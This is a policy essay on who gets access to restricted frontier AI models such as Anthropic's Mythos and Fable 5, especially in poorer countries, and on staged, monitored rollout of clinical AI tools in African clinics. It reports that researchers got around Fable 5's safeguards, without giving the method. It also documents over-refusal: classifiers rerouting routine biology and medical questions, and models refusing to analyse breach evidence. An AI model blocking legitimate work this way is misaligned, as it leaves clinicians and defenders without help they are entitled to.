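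Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. This count is closer to a process measure than an outcome, since a flaw stays dangerous until somebody repairs it and users install the repair. Anthropic acknowledges that checking, reporting and repairing flaws has become the bottleneck.

Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It chose ones where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. This protects many people through few partners, but it favours suppliers of very widely used software. A country of 20 million has no hospital network or payment system of its own on that scale. Its clinics and banks still benefit when a partner repairs software they also use, provided they install the updates,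 but software written only for that country may go unchecked. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need such tools, and the programme's 200 or so partners are at most 0.1% of that number.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but has safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. The version without the full safeguards remains restricted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current restricted version as available only to vetted organisations, although security teams and life scientists can now apply.

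### Who got access in poorer countries

Bloomberg reported in mid-April that British banks were due to get Mythos Preview within a week (*Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week*, 2026). Several large American banks reportedly had it already, while banks in South Africa and India were still asking for access.

Capitec, the South African bank with the most retail customers, had formally applied. Its chief executive, Graham Lee, told TechCentral that giving defenders the model before everyone else was "a very good thing". Standard Bank, also South African, said that developers should release such models broadly only once they understand the risks and have security measures in place. The South African Reserve Bank said only that it was monitoring developments. In June it listed Mythos Preview among the risks to the country's financial stability, according to Reuters'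 *SARB sees financial system staying resilient despite Iran war* (2026).

The Reserve Bank also has a seat on the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries and central banks. Anthropic planned to brief the board on the weaknesses Mythos had found, according to TechCentral's *Anthropic to brief financial regulators on Mythos AI risk* (2026). A briefing can help a central bank prepare, but the banks it oversees can't use a briefing to search their own software for weaknesses.

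In India, three payment companies, One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs, asked to test Mythos on their own systems (Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026)). The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met senior bankers and officials to discuss the threat (Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Triggers Bank Security Alarm, FM Sitharaman Steps In*). The government negotiated with Washington and Anthropic, seeking equitable access to protect critical infrastructure, according to Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*. The June expansion included India, according to TelecomLive's *India gets access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos Claude under Project Glasswing*.

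As far as these reports show, the banks and officials wanted a place on Anthropic's list and did not call for a public release. But they speak for large institutions in middle-income countries. Standard Bank, for example, employs more than 350 security specialists. Anthropic's announcement of the June expansion doesn't name the new partners or their countries, so it is unclear whether any are in low-income countries.

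Researchers have trouble getting access too. Sienka Dounia, an African AI safety researcher, said in an interview for a Brookings essay that he meets scepticism when he asks for access to models. As with expanded access to drugs, applicants can't appeal to anyone outside the company, and nobody counts the organisations that were refused or never asked.

### Whom withholding delays

Withholding a model mostly delays the spread of its capabilities. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that the best models with downloadable weights performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

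Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, examines who is delayed when a developer withholds a model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, will look for a substitute. They may steal the weights, train a copy on the model's answers or use a comparable foreign model. Defenders, such as small software teams, also look for a substitute but often lack these options.

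In Commey's model, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. If the developer releases the model, everyone has it at once. Release therefore adds an expected capability of

q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group. At Commey's baseline rates of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, the average wait is about 13 months for adversaries and 17 for defenders. The table shows the position after one year if the model is equally useful to everyone (q = 1). It includes opportunistic misusers, people who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get.

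| | Rate per year | Has a substitute anyway | Capability added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic misusers | About 0 | About 0% | About 1.00 |

Of the first two groups, defenders gain more from release because more of them would otherwise still be waiting for access. Withholding the model to protect defenders may therefore hinder them more than it hinders their most dangerous opponents.

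The result depends on rates that Commey chose for illustration and nobody has measured. If defenders were the faster group, with a rate of 1.5 against 0.2 for adversaries, release would add 0.22 to defenders and 0.82 to adversaries. Commey's full calculation also accounts for usefulness. It makes the model slightly more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95), which narrows the gap to 0.43 against 0.47.

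### Casual misuse and weights that nobody can recall

This doesn't settle the matter, mainly because of the opportunistic misusers in the table's last row. They won't steal weights or build a substitute, so withholding a model stops nearly all of them, while releasing it gives them almost its full capability.

Suppose a unit of capability does as much good in a defender's hands as harm in a sophisticated adversary's. Release then has a net benefit of 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11, before counting the opportunists. Opportunists gain a whole unit, so their misuse cancels this benefit if it does 11% as much harm per unit as the adversary's. Safeguards built into a released model can reduce opportunists' misuse. Commey assumes that these safeguards deter many casual users, although sophisticated users can remove them.

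The other reason is that a developer can't take back published weights, because anyone may have kept a copy. Irreversible losses like this raise the threshold for deployment. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did three days after releasing Fable 5.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). The government lifted the order on 30 June, having already let some American organisations resume using Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions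 on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The ability to recall a model is valuable if the model turns out to be dangerous. But a clinic in Nairobi that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access to it for over two weeks because of a dispute in Washington. Anthropic's other models kept working, so the clinic could have switched to one of those if its software allowed the change.

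In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, with exceptions for 18 allies, none of them African. In May, before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

Commey also compares whole policies, adding rough values for misuse, irreversible loss and the wider benefits of access. Under the baseline assumptions, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model for about 1.7 years and then publish the weights with safeguards. Publishing the weights with safeguards immediately is nearly as good. Keeping the model on the developer's servers indefinitely is clearly worse, and publishing the weights with minimal safeguards is worst.

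These rankings are sensitive to the model's assumptions. Indefinite control is best in 18% of 2,048 combinations of assumptions. That share falls to 8% with a narrower range of assumptions and rises to 32% with a wider one. The model is more useful for identifying what to measure than for choosing a policy.

It also shows that a head start like Project Glasswing works only if selected defenders finish their repairs before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If repairs take five months on average, the head start lasts a year, and adversaries find substitutes at the baseline rate, defenders have a 70% chance of finishing in time. The chance is 26% for a bank whose small technical team takes two years on average. Such a bank may need help with repairs as much as it needs the model.

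### Countries with little capacity to adapt

Some opponents of rapid release argue that poorer countries are less able to defend themselves against misuse. Rich countries can hope to live with dangerous models by strengthening their computer security, hospitals and emergency services. That takes engineers, trusted institutions and officials who can reach a developer quickly. Many poorer countries have too few of these and can't create them in a year or two. A power outage caused by an attack lasts longer where few engineers can repair the grid. An armed group could spread false reports in local languages against a new government that has no contacts at the technology companies. A developer who considers only how well the United States would cope with a release therefore ignores the places where it could do the most damage.

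Poorer countries can copy or buy some defences against misuse. A fix for common software written in California also works in Kampala, but a working emergency service is harder to import. Even if few people in some of these countries have the skills to misuse a model, that gives little protection from cyberattacks, because the attacker can be anywhere.

Both sides accept that these countries are poorly defended, but they disagree about whether attackers or defenders would benefit more from a release. In Commey's model, if a defender would need four years on average to find a substitute, release adds 0.78 to that defender's expected capability after one year, twice what it adds for sophisticated adversaries. This looks like a strong case for publishing the weights.

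But having a model's weights is different from being able to use them. The Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 in July 2026 and recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors. The Brookings essay cites a survey of African data scientists in which 1% had such processors on site and another 4% paid to use them remotely. A single Nvidia A100, already an old processor, cost 75% of Kenya's annual income per person. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) points out that governments can't easily fill the gap, because many have heavy debts and little money to spend on AI. If the slow defender could use only 40% of the model's capability, its gain from release would fall from 0.78 to 0.31, below the adversaries' 0.39.

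Smaller open models avoid much of this problem. One of OpenAI's runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, so a clinic with a poor connection could run it locally, though such models may give bad advice in languages like Hausa. For the most dangerous capabilities, it is probably better to let more defenders in poorer countries use a model on the developer's servers. They would need no special processors, and casual misusers would be kept out. Capitec and the Indian companies asked for roughly this. The main drawback is that defenders would depend on a foreign company and its government, either of which could end their access.

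### Needless refusals

Withholding Mythos Preview probably did little direct harm to patients. Penda's assistant runs on a much older model, and clinical officers don't need a model that can break into secure computer systems. Patients are more likely to suffer if the safeguards on a generally available model block ordinary medical questions.

Fable 5 uses classifiers, separate AI systems that check for potential misuse. If one flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model called Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic says this affects less than 5% of sessions on average. At launch, however, Anthropic sent most requests related to biology and chemistry to the older model. A low overall rate can include a very high rate in one subject. If 4% of sessions concerned biology and the classifiers flagged them all, the overall rate would be only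 4%, but every biology student would get the weaker model.

Silicon Canals reported that within a day of launch, Fable 5 was rerouting routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines, prions and cancer. These examples don't show how often this happened, and neither does the 5% figure, because it covers every subject and includes requests that the classifiers correctly flagged.

Researchers could fairly easily measure how often the model refuses or reroutes medical questions by giving it the Rwandan health workers' questions in both English and Kinyarwanda. Clinicians could then judge whether the replacement answers were worse. Testing both languages matters because many guardrails work poorly in African languages.

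Anthropic openly accepts this drawback. It said at launch that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and that it wanted to narrow them as soon as possible. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the cybersecurity classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless to catch more of the dangerous ones. Anthropic made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that it could release the model's other abilities widely.

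The threshold rule shows why this can be reasonable. If answering a dangerous request does 1,000 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one, the developer should block any request with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of being dangerous. Nearly all requests close to that threshold will be harmless. Rerouting a harmless request does less harm than refusing it, which justifies an even lower threshold for rerouting. But if a clinical officer with no doctor to consult loses ten times as much from a refusal as the average user, the right threshold for her is about 1%, which a classifier can't apply without information about the user.

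Anthropic's programmes for vetted users address this problem only for security teams and life science researchers. A rural clinic would probably struggle to apply even if it were eligible.

Public criticism can also push a developer towards more refusals. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine programming. According to Anthropic, much weaker models could do everything the technique had obtained from Fable 5. If so, the change prevented little harm and hindered harmless work, much as critics of the FDA would predict. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the danger, although government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were very strong.

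Refusals can do the most harm in an emergency. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating a break-in to its systems. Commey recounts that commercial models refused to analyse the evidence because it contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines. A doctor treating a poisoning could face a similar refusal, since her questions about treatment may resemble a poisoner's. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on commercial models and having a vetted model of one's own in reserve. Few clinics in underserved settings could afford to run such a model at the same standard.

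A user who knows about a restriction can complain or try another model. Fable 5 also launched with a covert limit on its use for AI research, which Anthropic withdrew after a backlash from researchers and developers (Fortune, 2026). Those users had the expertise and public platforms to object. If a developer covertly weakened a model's medical answers, a clinical officer would probably conclude that the model was bad at medicine.

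## Limited deployment with monitoring

Anthropic chose an option between full release and withholding when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to some organisations before others. A health ministry can do something similar with a clinical tool. In a limited deployment, the gatekeeper restricts use by place, number or duration, collects data, and sets a rule for when to stop or expand. Health economists have worked out how large such a deployment should be and when a gatekeeper should require a study.

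### Approving a product by degrees

When the FDA approves a drug, access can expand overnight from a few thousand trial participants to any patient whose doctor prescribes it. *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* (Manski, 2007) proposes that the FDA let use grow gradually as evidence accumulates. It also points out that wrongful refusals tend to be permanent, because nobody takes a rejected drug, so nobody collects the data that would reveal the mistake.

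Manski relies on minimax regret, the rule that limits how much worse a choice can turn out than the best choice in hindsight. Suppose a gatekeeper gives a product to a share s of patients, and that B and H are the largest plausible benefit and harm. If the product is harmful, the regret is sH, the harm to those who got it. If it is beneficial, the regret is (1 − s)B, the benefit the others missed. The larger of these is as small as possible when the two are equal, which gives

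s = B / (H + B)

In the clinic without a doctor, where B was 8 and H was 4, the share is two-thirds. The regret is then at most 2.7 serious mistakes per 1,000 visits, compared with 4 for deploying everywhere and 8 for withholding. But if the tool has a 60% chance of being beneficial, deploying to two-thirds prevents only 2.1 mistakes per 1,000 visits on average, while deploying everywhere prevents 3.2. Manski's rule therefore suits a gatekeeper who can't credibly estimate that chance.

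As results arrive, the range of plausible outcomes narrows and the gatekeeper recalculates the share. In Manski's example, patients with a deadly disease live for an average of 3.5 of the next five years on the existing treatment. At first, the gatekeeper knows only that the average on the new drug could be anywhere from zero to five years. The actual average is 4.3 years, but the gatekeeper learns this only as the years pass.

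| Year | Plausible average survival on the new drug | Share of new patients who get it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 5 years | 30% |
| 1 | 0.90 to 4.50 | 28% |
| 2 | 1.78 to 4.42 | 35% |
| 3 | 2.64 to 4.36 | 50% |
| 4 | 3.48 to 4.32 | 98% |
| 5 | 4.30 | 100% |

The share dips after the first year even though the new drug halved the death rate, because the deaths that occurred ruled out the best case. Compared with withholding the drug for five years, partial approval gains about half of what immediate approval would have. It also exposes fewer than a third of patients while the drug might still be a disaster.

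Ideally, the gatekeeper would randomly assign every patient in the country to a treatment. Manski's more practical version is a licence to sell a limited quantity of the new treatment for a limited time, during a trial long enough to measure outcomes such as survival. Such limits should be easier to enforce for AI than for pills when the model runs on the developer's servers, because the developer can count and cap visits.

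Nobody knows at this stage whether the drug is beneficial or harmful, which weakens the Healthcare Economist blog's objection that limiting a beneficial drug is hard to justify and that there is no reason to sell a harmful one. The blog has a stronger objection that longer trials make drugs more expensive to develop, and Manski leaves the effect on innovation open. Some people may also find it unfair that luck determines which of two similar patients gets the drug. Manski answers that both had the same chance beforehand, and that societies already use lotteries for jury service and military drafts.

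### When to insist on a study

*A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) describes two options between approval and rejection. Under "only in research", patients can get a product only within a suitable study. Under "approval with research", the product is generally available while a study runs. The paper's test of benefit includes cost, because money spent on one product can't be spent on other patients.

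The table lists the main cases in which a study would be worth doing. When a study isn't worth doing, the gatekeeper can usually just approve or reject deployment.

| Situation | Best option |
|---|---|
| The product is probably worth its cost, and a study can continue after approval | Approval with research |
| The product is probably worth its cost, but approval would make the study impossible | Only in research, if future patients gain more from the study than current patients lose by waiting; otherwise approval |
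| The product is probably worth its cost, but approval commits large costs that nobody can recover | Often only in research, even if a study could continue after approval |
| The product is probably not worth its cost, but a study could show otherwise | Only in research |
| The product is probably not worth its cost, and only wide use can provide the evidence | Approval with research, if the evidence is worth more than the expected loss; otherwise rejection |

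AI Consult's model costs four cents per patient, but a low price isn't enough reason to deploy it. Claxton and colleagues note that even a free product may belong only in research if it might do serious harm.

An imaginary ministry's clinics record 1.2 million visits a year. The tool again has a 60% chance of preventing 8 serious mistakes per 1,000 visits and a 40% chance of adding 4. A one-year study in a tenth of the clinics, with the tool in half of them, would show which is true, and nobody would ever find out without a study.

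| Mistakes prevented, on average | Tool lasts five years | Tool lasts two years |
|---|---|---|
| Approval without a study | 19,200 | 7,700 |
| Only in research for the first year | 23,200 | 6,000 |
| Approval with research | 26,700 | 9,400 |

Approval with research is the best option in both columns, provided that the ministry can keep some clinics without the tool for comparison and can withdraw it everywhere if it proves harmful. Using the tool only in research becomes the better choice if withdrawing it after general approval would leave lasting damage equivalent to more than about 8,600 mistakes, and withdrawing it from the study clinics alone would leave almost none.

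If general approval would make the study impossible, waiting for it is worthwhile only if the ministry would use the tool for about three years or more. Claxton and colleagues make the same point about any product that may soon be replaced by a better one. For AI, this favours quick studies over long ones.

The ministry also needs the power to make the study happen. Walker, Sculpher and colleagues, in *Coverage with Evidence Development, Only in Research, Risk Sharing*, tie the choice partly to the purchaser's authority over access, research and price. A ministry that can't compel a study is in effect just approving the product. The study may then come late or fail, as some trials did after accelerated approval of cancer drugs.

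### A design for a tool that checks notes

If the ministry wants to introduce a tool like AI Consult in 200 public clinics, it should first spend a few months measuring how patients fare without it, including those whose clinicians already use public chatbots. Agweyu and colleagues found fewer treatment failures than they expected when planning their trial, which made a modest effect harder to detect. They also excluded patients who needed emergency stabilisation or immediate referral. The ministry should follow these patients too, since mistakes can hurt them most.

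The ministry then draws lots to decide which 50 clinics start each quarter. Every clinic gets the tool within a year unless the results are bad, and the clinics still waiting serve as the comparison group. Because both groups go through the same malaria season, the season can't explain a difference between them.

Randomising whole clinics also avoids some problems that arose when researchers randomised individual officers at Penda. In that study, 306 patients saw officers from both groups, and a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to AI Consult. Officers who share a clinic also talk to each other about cases.

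Before the first clinic starts, the ministry should write down which results would stop the programme and which would expand it. It could use Manski's formula to set the size of the next step, but the answer depends a lot on which outcome it chooses. In Penda's trial, the plausible effect on treatment failures ran from 13 fewer per 1,000 patients to one more, so the formula gives a share of 13 / (13 + 1), or 93%. For hospital admissions and deaths, the range was roughly 2.6 fewer to 3.4 more, which gives 43%. The formula assumes firm limits and these are only statistical ranges, but a ministry that looked only at treatment failures would still expand much too confidently.

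Checking the data repeatedly makes false findings more likely. If researchers apply the usual 5% test at five points during the programme, a tool that makes no difference has about a 14% chance of appearing to make one. They therefore need a stricter test at each check before they declare a benefit. The ministry can tolerate more false alarms about harm, because it can pause software and restart it later.

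Each update to the model needs a new test. Researchers can first run the new version on saved cases, then run a small trial in which a randomly chosen half of the clinics get the new version while the others keep the old one.

Clinics should file an incident report every month, even when they have had no incidents, so that the ministry can tell a safe clinic from one that has stopped reporting. Independent staff should also phone a random sample of patients, including those whose visits got only green lights. When they find a serious fault, they should warn the developer and every country that uses the same model.

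Some patients may still get hurt. Proving that the tool caused a particular child's death will rarely be possible, so a compensation scheme that required proof would pay almost nobody. A no-fault fund could instead pay whenever serious harm followed advice that an independent panel judged wrong, even if the officer should have noticed the error. One $5,000 payment per 100,000 visits would cost five cents a visit, slightly more than the model itself, and one per 10,000 visits would cost 50 cents. If the developer had to pay part of this, it would have a reason to prevent the harm.

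### How many patients it takes to find a rare harm

Even a pilot that follows this design carefully can miss a rare harm. If a harm affects a fraction r of patients, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − r)^n. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so a study with no cases can't rule out a rate below that. Reviewers found no serious harm caused by the tool among the 4,693 patients in the AI group of Penda's trial. The true rate could still be as high as one in 1,600, which would mean about 770 patients a year for the imaginary ministry.

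Even this calculation assumes that doctors would recognise the harm. If the harm looks like a common illness, as the heart attacks caused by Vioxx did, finding it takes a comparison group and a much larger study. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations by Sam Waton and Jishnu Das in which detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions required more than 100,000 patients. The trial's partners decided not to extend it, partly because of the cost.

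A standard formula gives similar numbers. The table assumes that, without the tool, 3.7 in 1,000 patients go to hospital or die, as in Penda's comparison group, and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

| Increase in admissions and deaths | Extra cases per 10,000 patients | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37 | 13,000 |
| 50% | 18 | 43,000 |
| 25% | 9 | 154,000 |
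| 10% | 4 | 900,000 |

Randomising clinics raises these numbers, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes. With m patients per clinic and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many patients. If ρ is 0.001, an illustrative value, a trial in 1,000 clinics needs about 182,000 patients to detect a 25% increase. In 50 clinics, no number of patients would be enough, because each extra patient from the same clinic adds less information, and the total can never exceed that from 50 / 0.001 = 50,000 unrelated patients. Staggering the start dates eases this limit, because researchers can also compare each clinic with its own earlier results.

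Countries can pool their trials to study more patients. The health nonprofit PATH and its partners have three trials of language-model tools in African primary care, according to PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers*. Three trials the size of Penda's would include about 28,000 patients in total, enough to detect a doubling of admissions and deaths but not a 50% increase. Pooling also works only if the trials count the same events in the same way, which is one reason PATH's *Global Learning Agenda on Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) calls for common measures. Even then, pooled results could fail to reveal one dangerous tool among several safe ones.

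After a tool spreads, a registry could record which version each clinic uses, when the clinic started using it, and which patients later went to hospital or died. PATH describes an Indian chatbot, SMARThealth GPT, meant to support more than a million health workers who care for about 25 million pregnant women. If it seriously harmed one woman in 100,000, 250 women would be harmed, but a pilot with 10,000 women would have a 90% chance of seeing no cases. A registry could reveal such a harm, but the clinics that adopt a tool first may be better run than the rest, which would bias comparisons between them. Choosing start dates at random removes most of that bias.

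### What current rules require

Few rules yet require most of these steps. The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release and report serious incidents, but the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Those rules still apply in the meantime.

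In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians from device regulation, as long as the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The studies in Kano and Nairobi suggest that this review is a weak safeguard, since clinicians there were poor at telling good advice from bad. For AI that counts as a device, the FDA can approve a plan for future changes. This could work well for updates if the plan specifies how the maker will test each one.

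WHO's 2024 guidance on large AI models recommends independent audits after wide release, but WHO can't enforce them. In Kenya, the device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its scope, so the ministry, the counties or a funder would have to insist on monitoring.

Regulatory sandboxes could provide the supervised trial that these rules lack. Most experience with them comes from finance, where studies have tended to measure how much investment companies attracted. Those findings are little help to a ministry that wants to know whether a sandbox prevents injuries.

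### Whether evidence or rollout comes first

In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI committed $50 million in funding, technology and support to help bring AI tools to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, according to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026). The plan begins in Rwanda, with more than 50 clinics (CIO Insider's *Rwanda to Test AI-Powered Technology in Clinics* (2026)). OpenAI calls it a pilot and promises to judge it by whether it improves care, but its announcement mentions no comparison group and no rule for stopping.

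A month later, the Gates Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Wellcome announced $60 million for a programme called Evidence for AI in Health. The Gates Foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026) cites a count of 86 randomised trials of AI health tools between 2018 and 2023, of which only four were in low- and middle-income countries. The programme will fund more such trials, along with studies of cost and public trust. Its first call is for decision tools that are "ready for real-world use", according to J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) RFP*.

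Citizen Digital's *APHRC joins Ksh.7.7B global initiative to strengthen AI in health across Africa* reports that the programme will run for three years and aims to produce evidence before countries adopt these tools at scale. It will end in early 2029, after the target date for the 1,000 clinics. Some studies will finish sooner, but many clinics could have the tools before the results are available.

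Bill Gates supports an early rollout. Speaking in Rwanda in July, he said that AI left to its normal course would benefit rich countries first, which would be "a great injustice", and that tools for health workers would "save many, many lives" (allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026)). The history of medicines supports his first claim, but no trial has yet shown that language-model assistants save lives on that scale. Devex's opinion article *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* warns against celebrating before the evidence is complete, and mentions the headlines about Penda's first large study, which came out almost a year before the randomised trial's results.

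Rwanda and its partners can start early and still gather good evidence. A thousand clinics can't all begin in the same month, so choosing their order by lottery need not slow the rollout much. If researchers followed about 182,000 patients while half the clinics were still waiting, they could detect a 25% increase in admissions and deaths, which they probably couldn't do with the first 50 clinics alone. At an illustrative $2 per patient, the follow-up would cost $364,000, less than 1% of the $50 million.

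Language is a reason to delay deployment longer in some clinics. About 75% of Rwandans speak Kinyarwanda. In Africanews' *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics* (2026), the head of the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda warns that tools that don't work in Kinyarwanda would be a serious barrier to care.

### When safety and innovation conflict

Wiaterek and Perlo (2025), in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, call the choice between safety and innovation a "false dichotomy". They use "Global Majority" to mean, roughly, the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They argue that safety work lets these countries develop lasting AI industries.

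The Philippines spent over $2 billion on the Bataan nuclear plant, which never operated. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, blame a failure to consider local risks. They think Kenya's mobile payment service M-PESA succeeded because its security and the institutions behind it won users' trust.

These cases show that safety can help innovation, but not that it always does. M-PESA is also an example of permission before full regulation, because Kenya's central bank let it start in 2007, years before the country had a law on mobile payments. The paper's estimate that cybercrime costs African nations 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion, is clearly wrong, because it would make the continent's GDP about $41 billion, which is less than Kenya's alone.

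Safety is most compatible with innovation when the safety measures make a tool more useful or take very little time. Testing in Kinyarwanda, for example, finds dangerous errors and helps the developer fix a tool that patients couldn't otherwise use. Safety also helps innovation when one disaster could turn people against later products, as happened with other vaccines after Dengvaxia.

Precaution conflicts with access when it delays a tool that works. For the imaginary ministry, restricting the tool to a study for a year prevented about 4,000 more mistakes than immediate approval if the tool lasted five years, but 1,700 fewer if it lasted two. Staggered starts and faster studies can reduce this conflict, but a ministry has little reason to use them unless it recognizes the problem.

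### Who should decide and who should pay

The Gates Foundation is funding both the rollout and part of the research, and OpenAI is helping to lead a project that could promote its own technology, so neither should decide when to stop. A Rwandan commentary on allAfrica proposes a small national review group based in the Ministry of Health, with clear responsibility when things go wrong. The group should include clinicians and patients from the clinics concerned and be able to switch the tool off without the developer's consent.

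Separating facts from values also helps. In Manski's plan, an expert board estimates the range of plausible results, and the regulator applies a measure of welfare stated in advance. Statisticians can say how many extra deaths are consistent with the data, but they have no special authority to decide how many a community should risk.

Poor countries can't easily pay for the research. The Borgen Project's *AI Tools Outperform Clinicians in Rwanda Study* cites a World Bank estimate that universal health coverage costs about $60 per person in low-income countries, where governments and donors provide about $17. Funding a large trial from that $17 would leave less for other patients' care. International funders should pay for the trials, since every country considering the tool can use the results. The developer should pay to retest its own updates, because it decides when to make them. If that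 expense would make the developer leave poor countries, a funder could share it.

Routine use is harder to fund than a limited deployment. The Gates Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years, but its chief executive, Mark Suzman, says that savings from AI can't make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health (Bishop 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*). Clinics that come to rely on a donated tool during those two years will still need someone to pay for it afterward.
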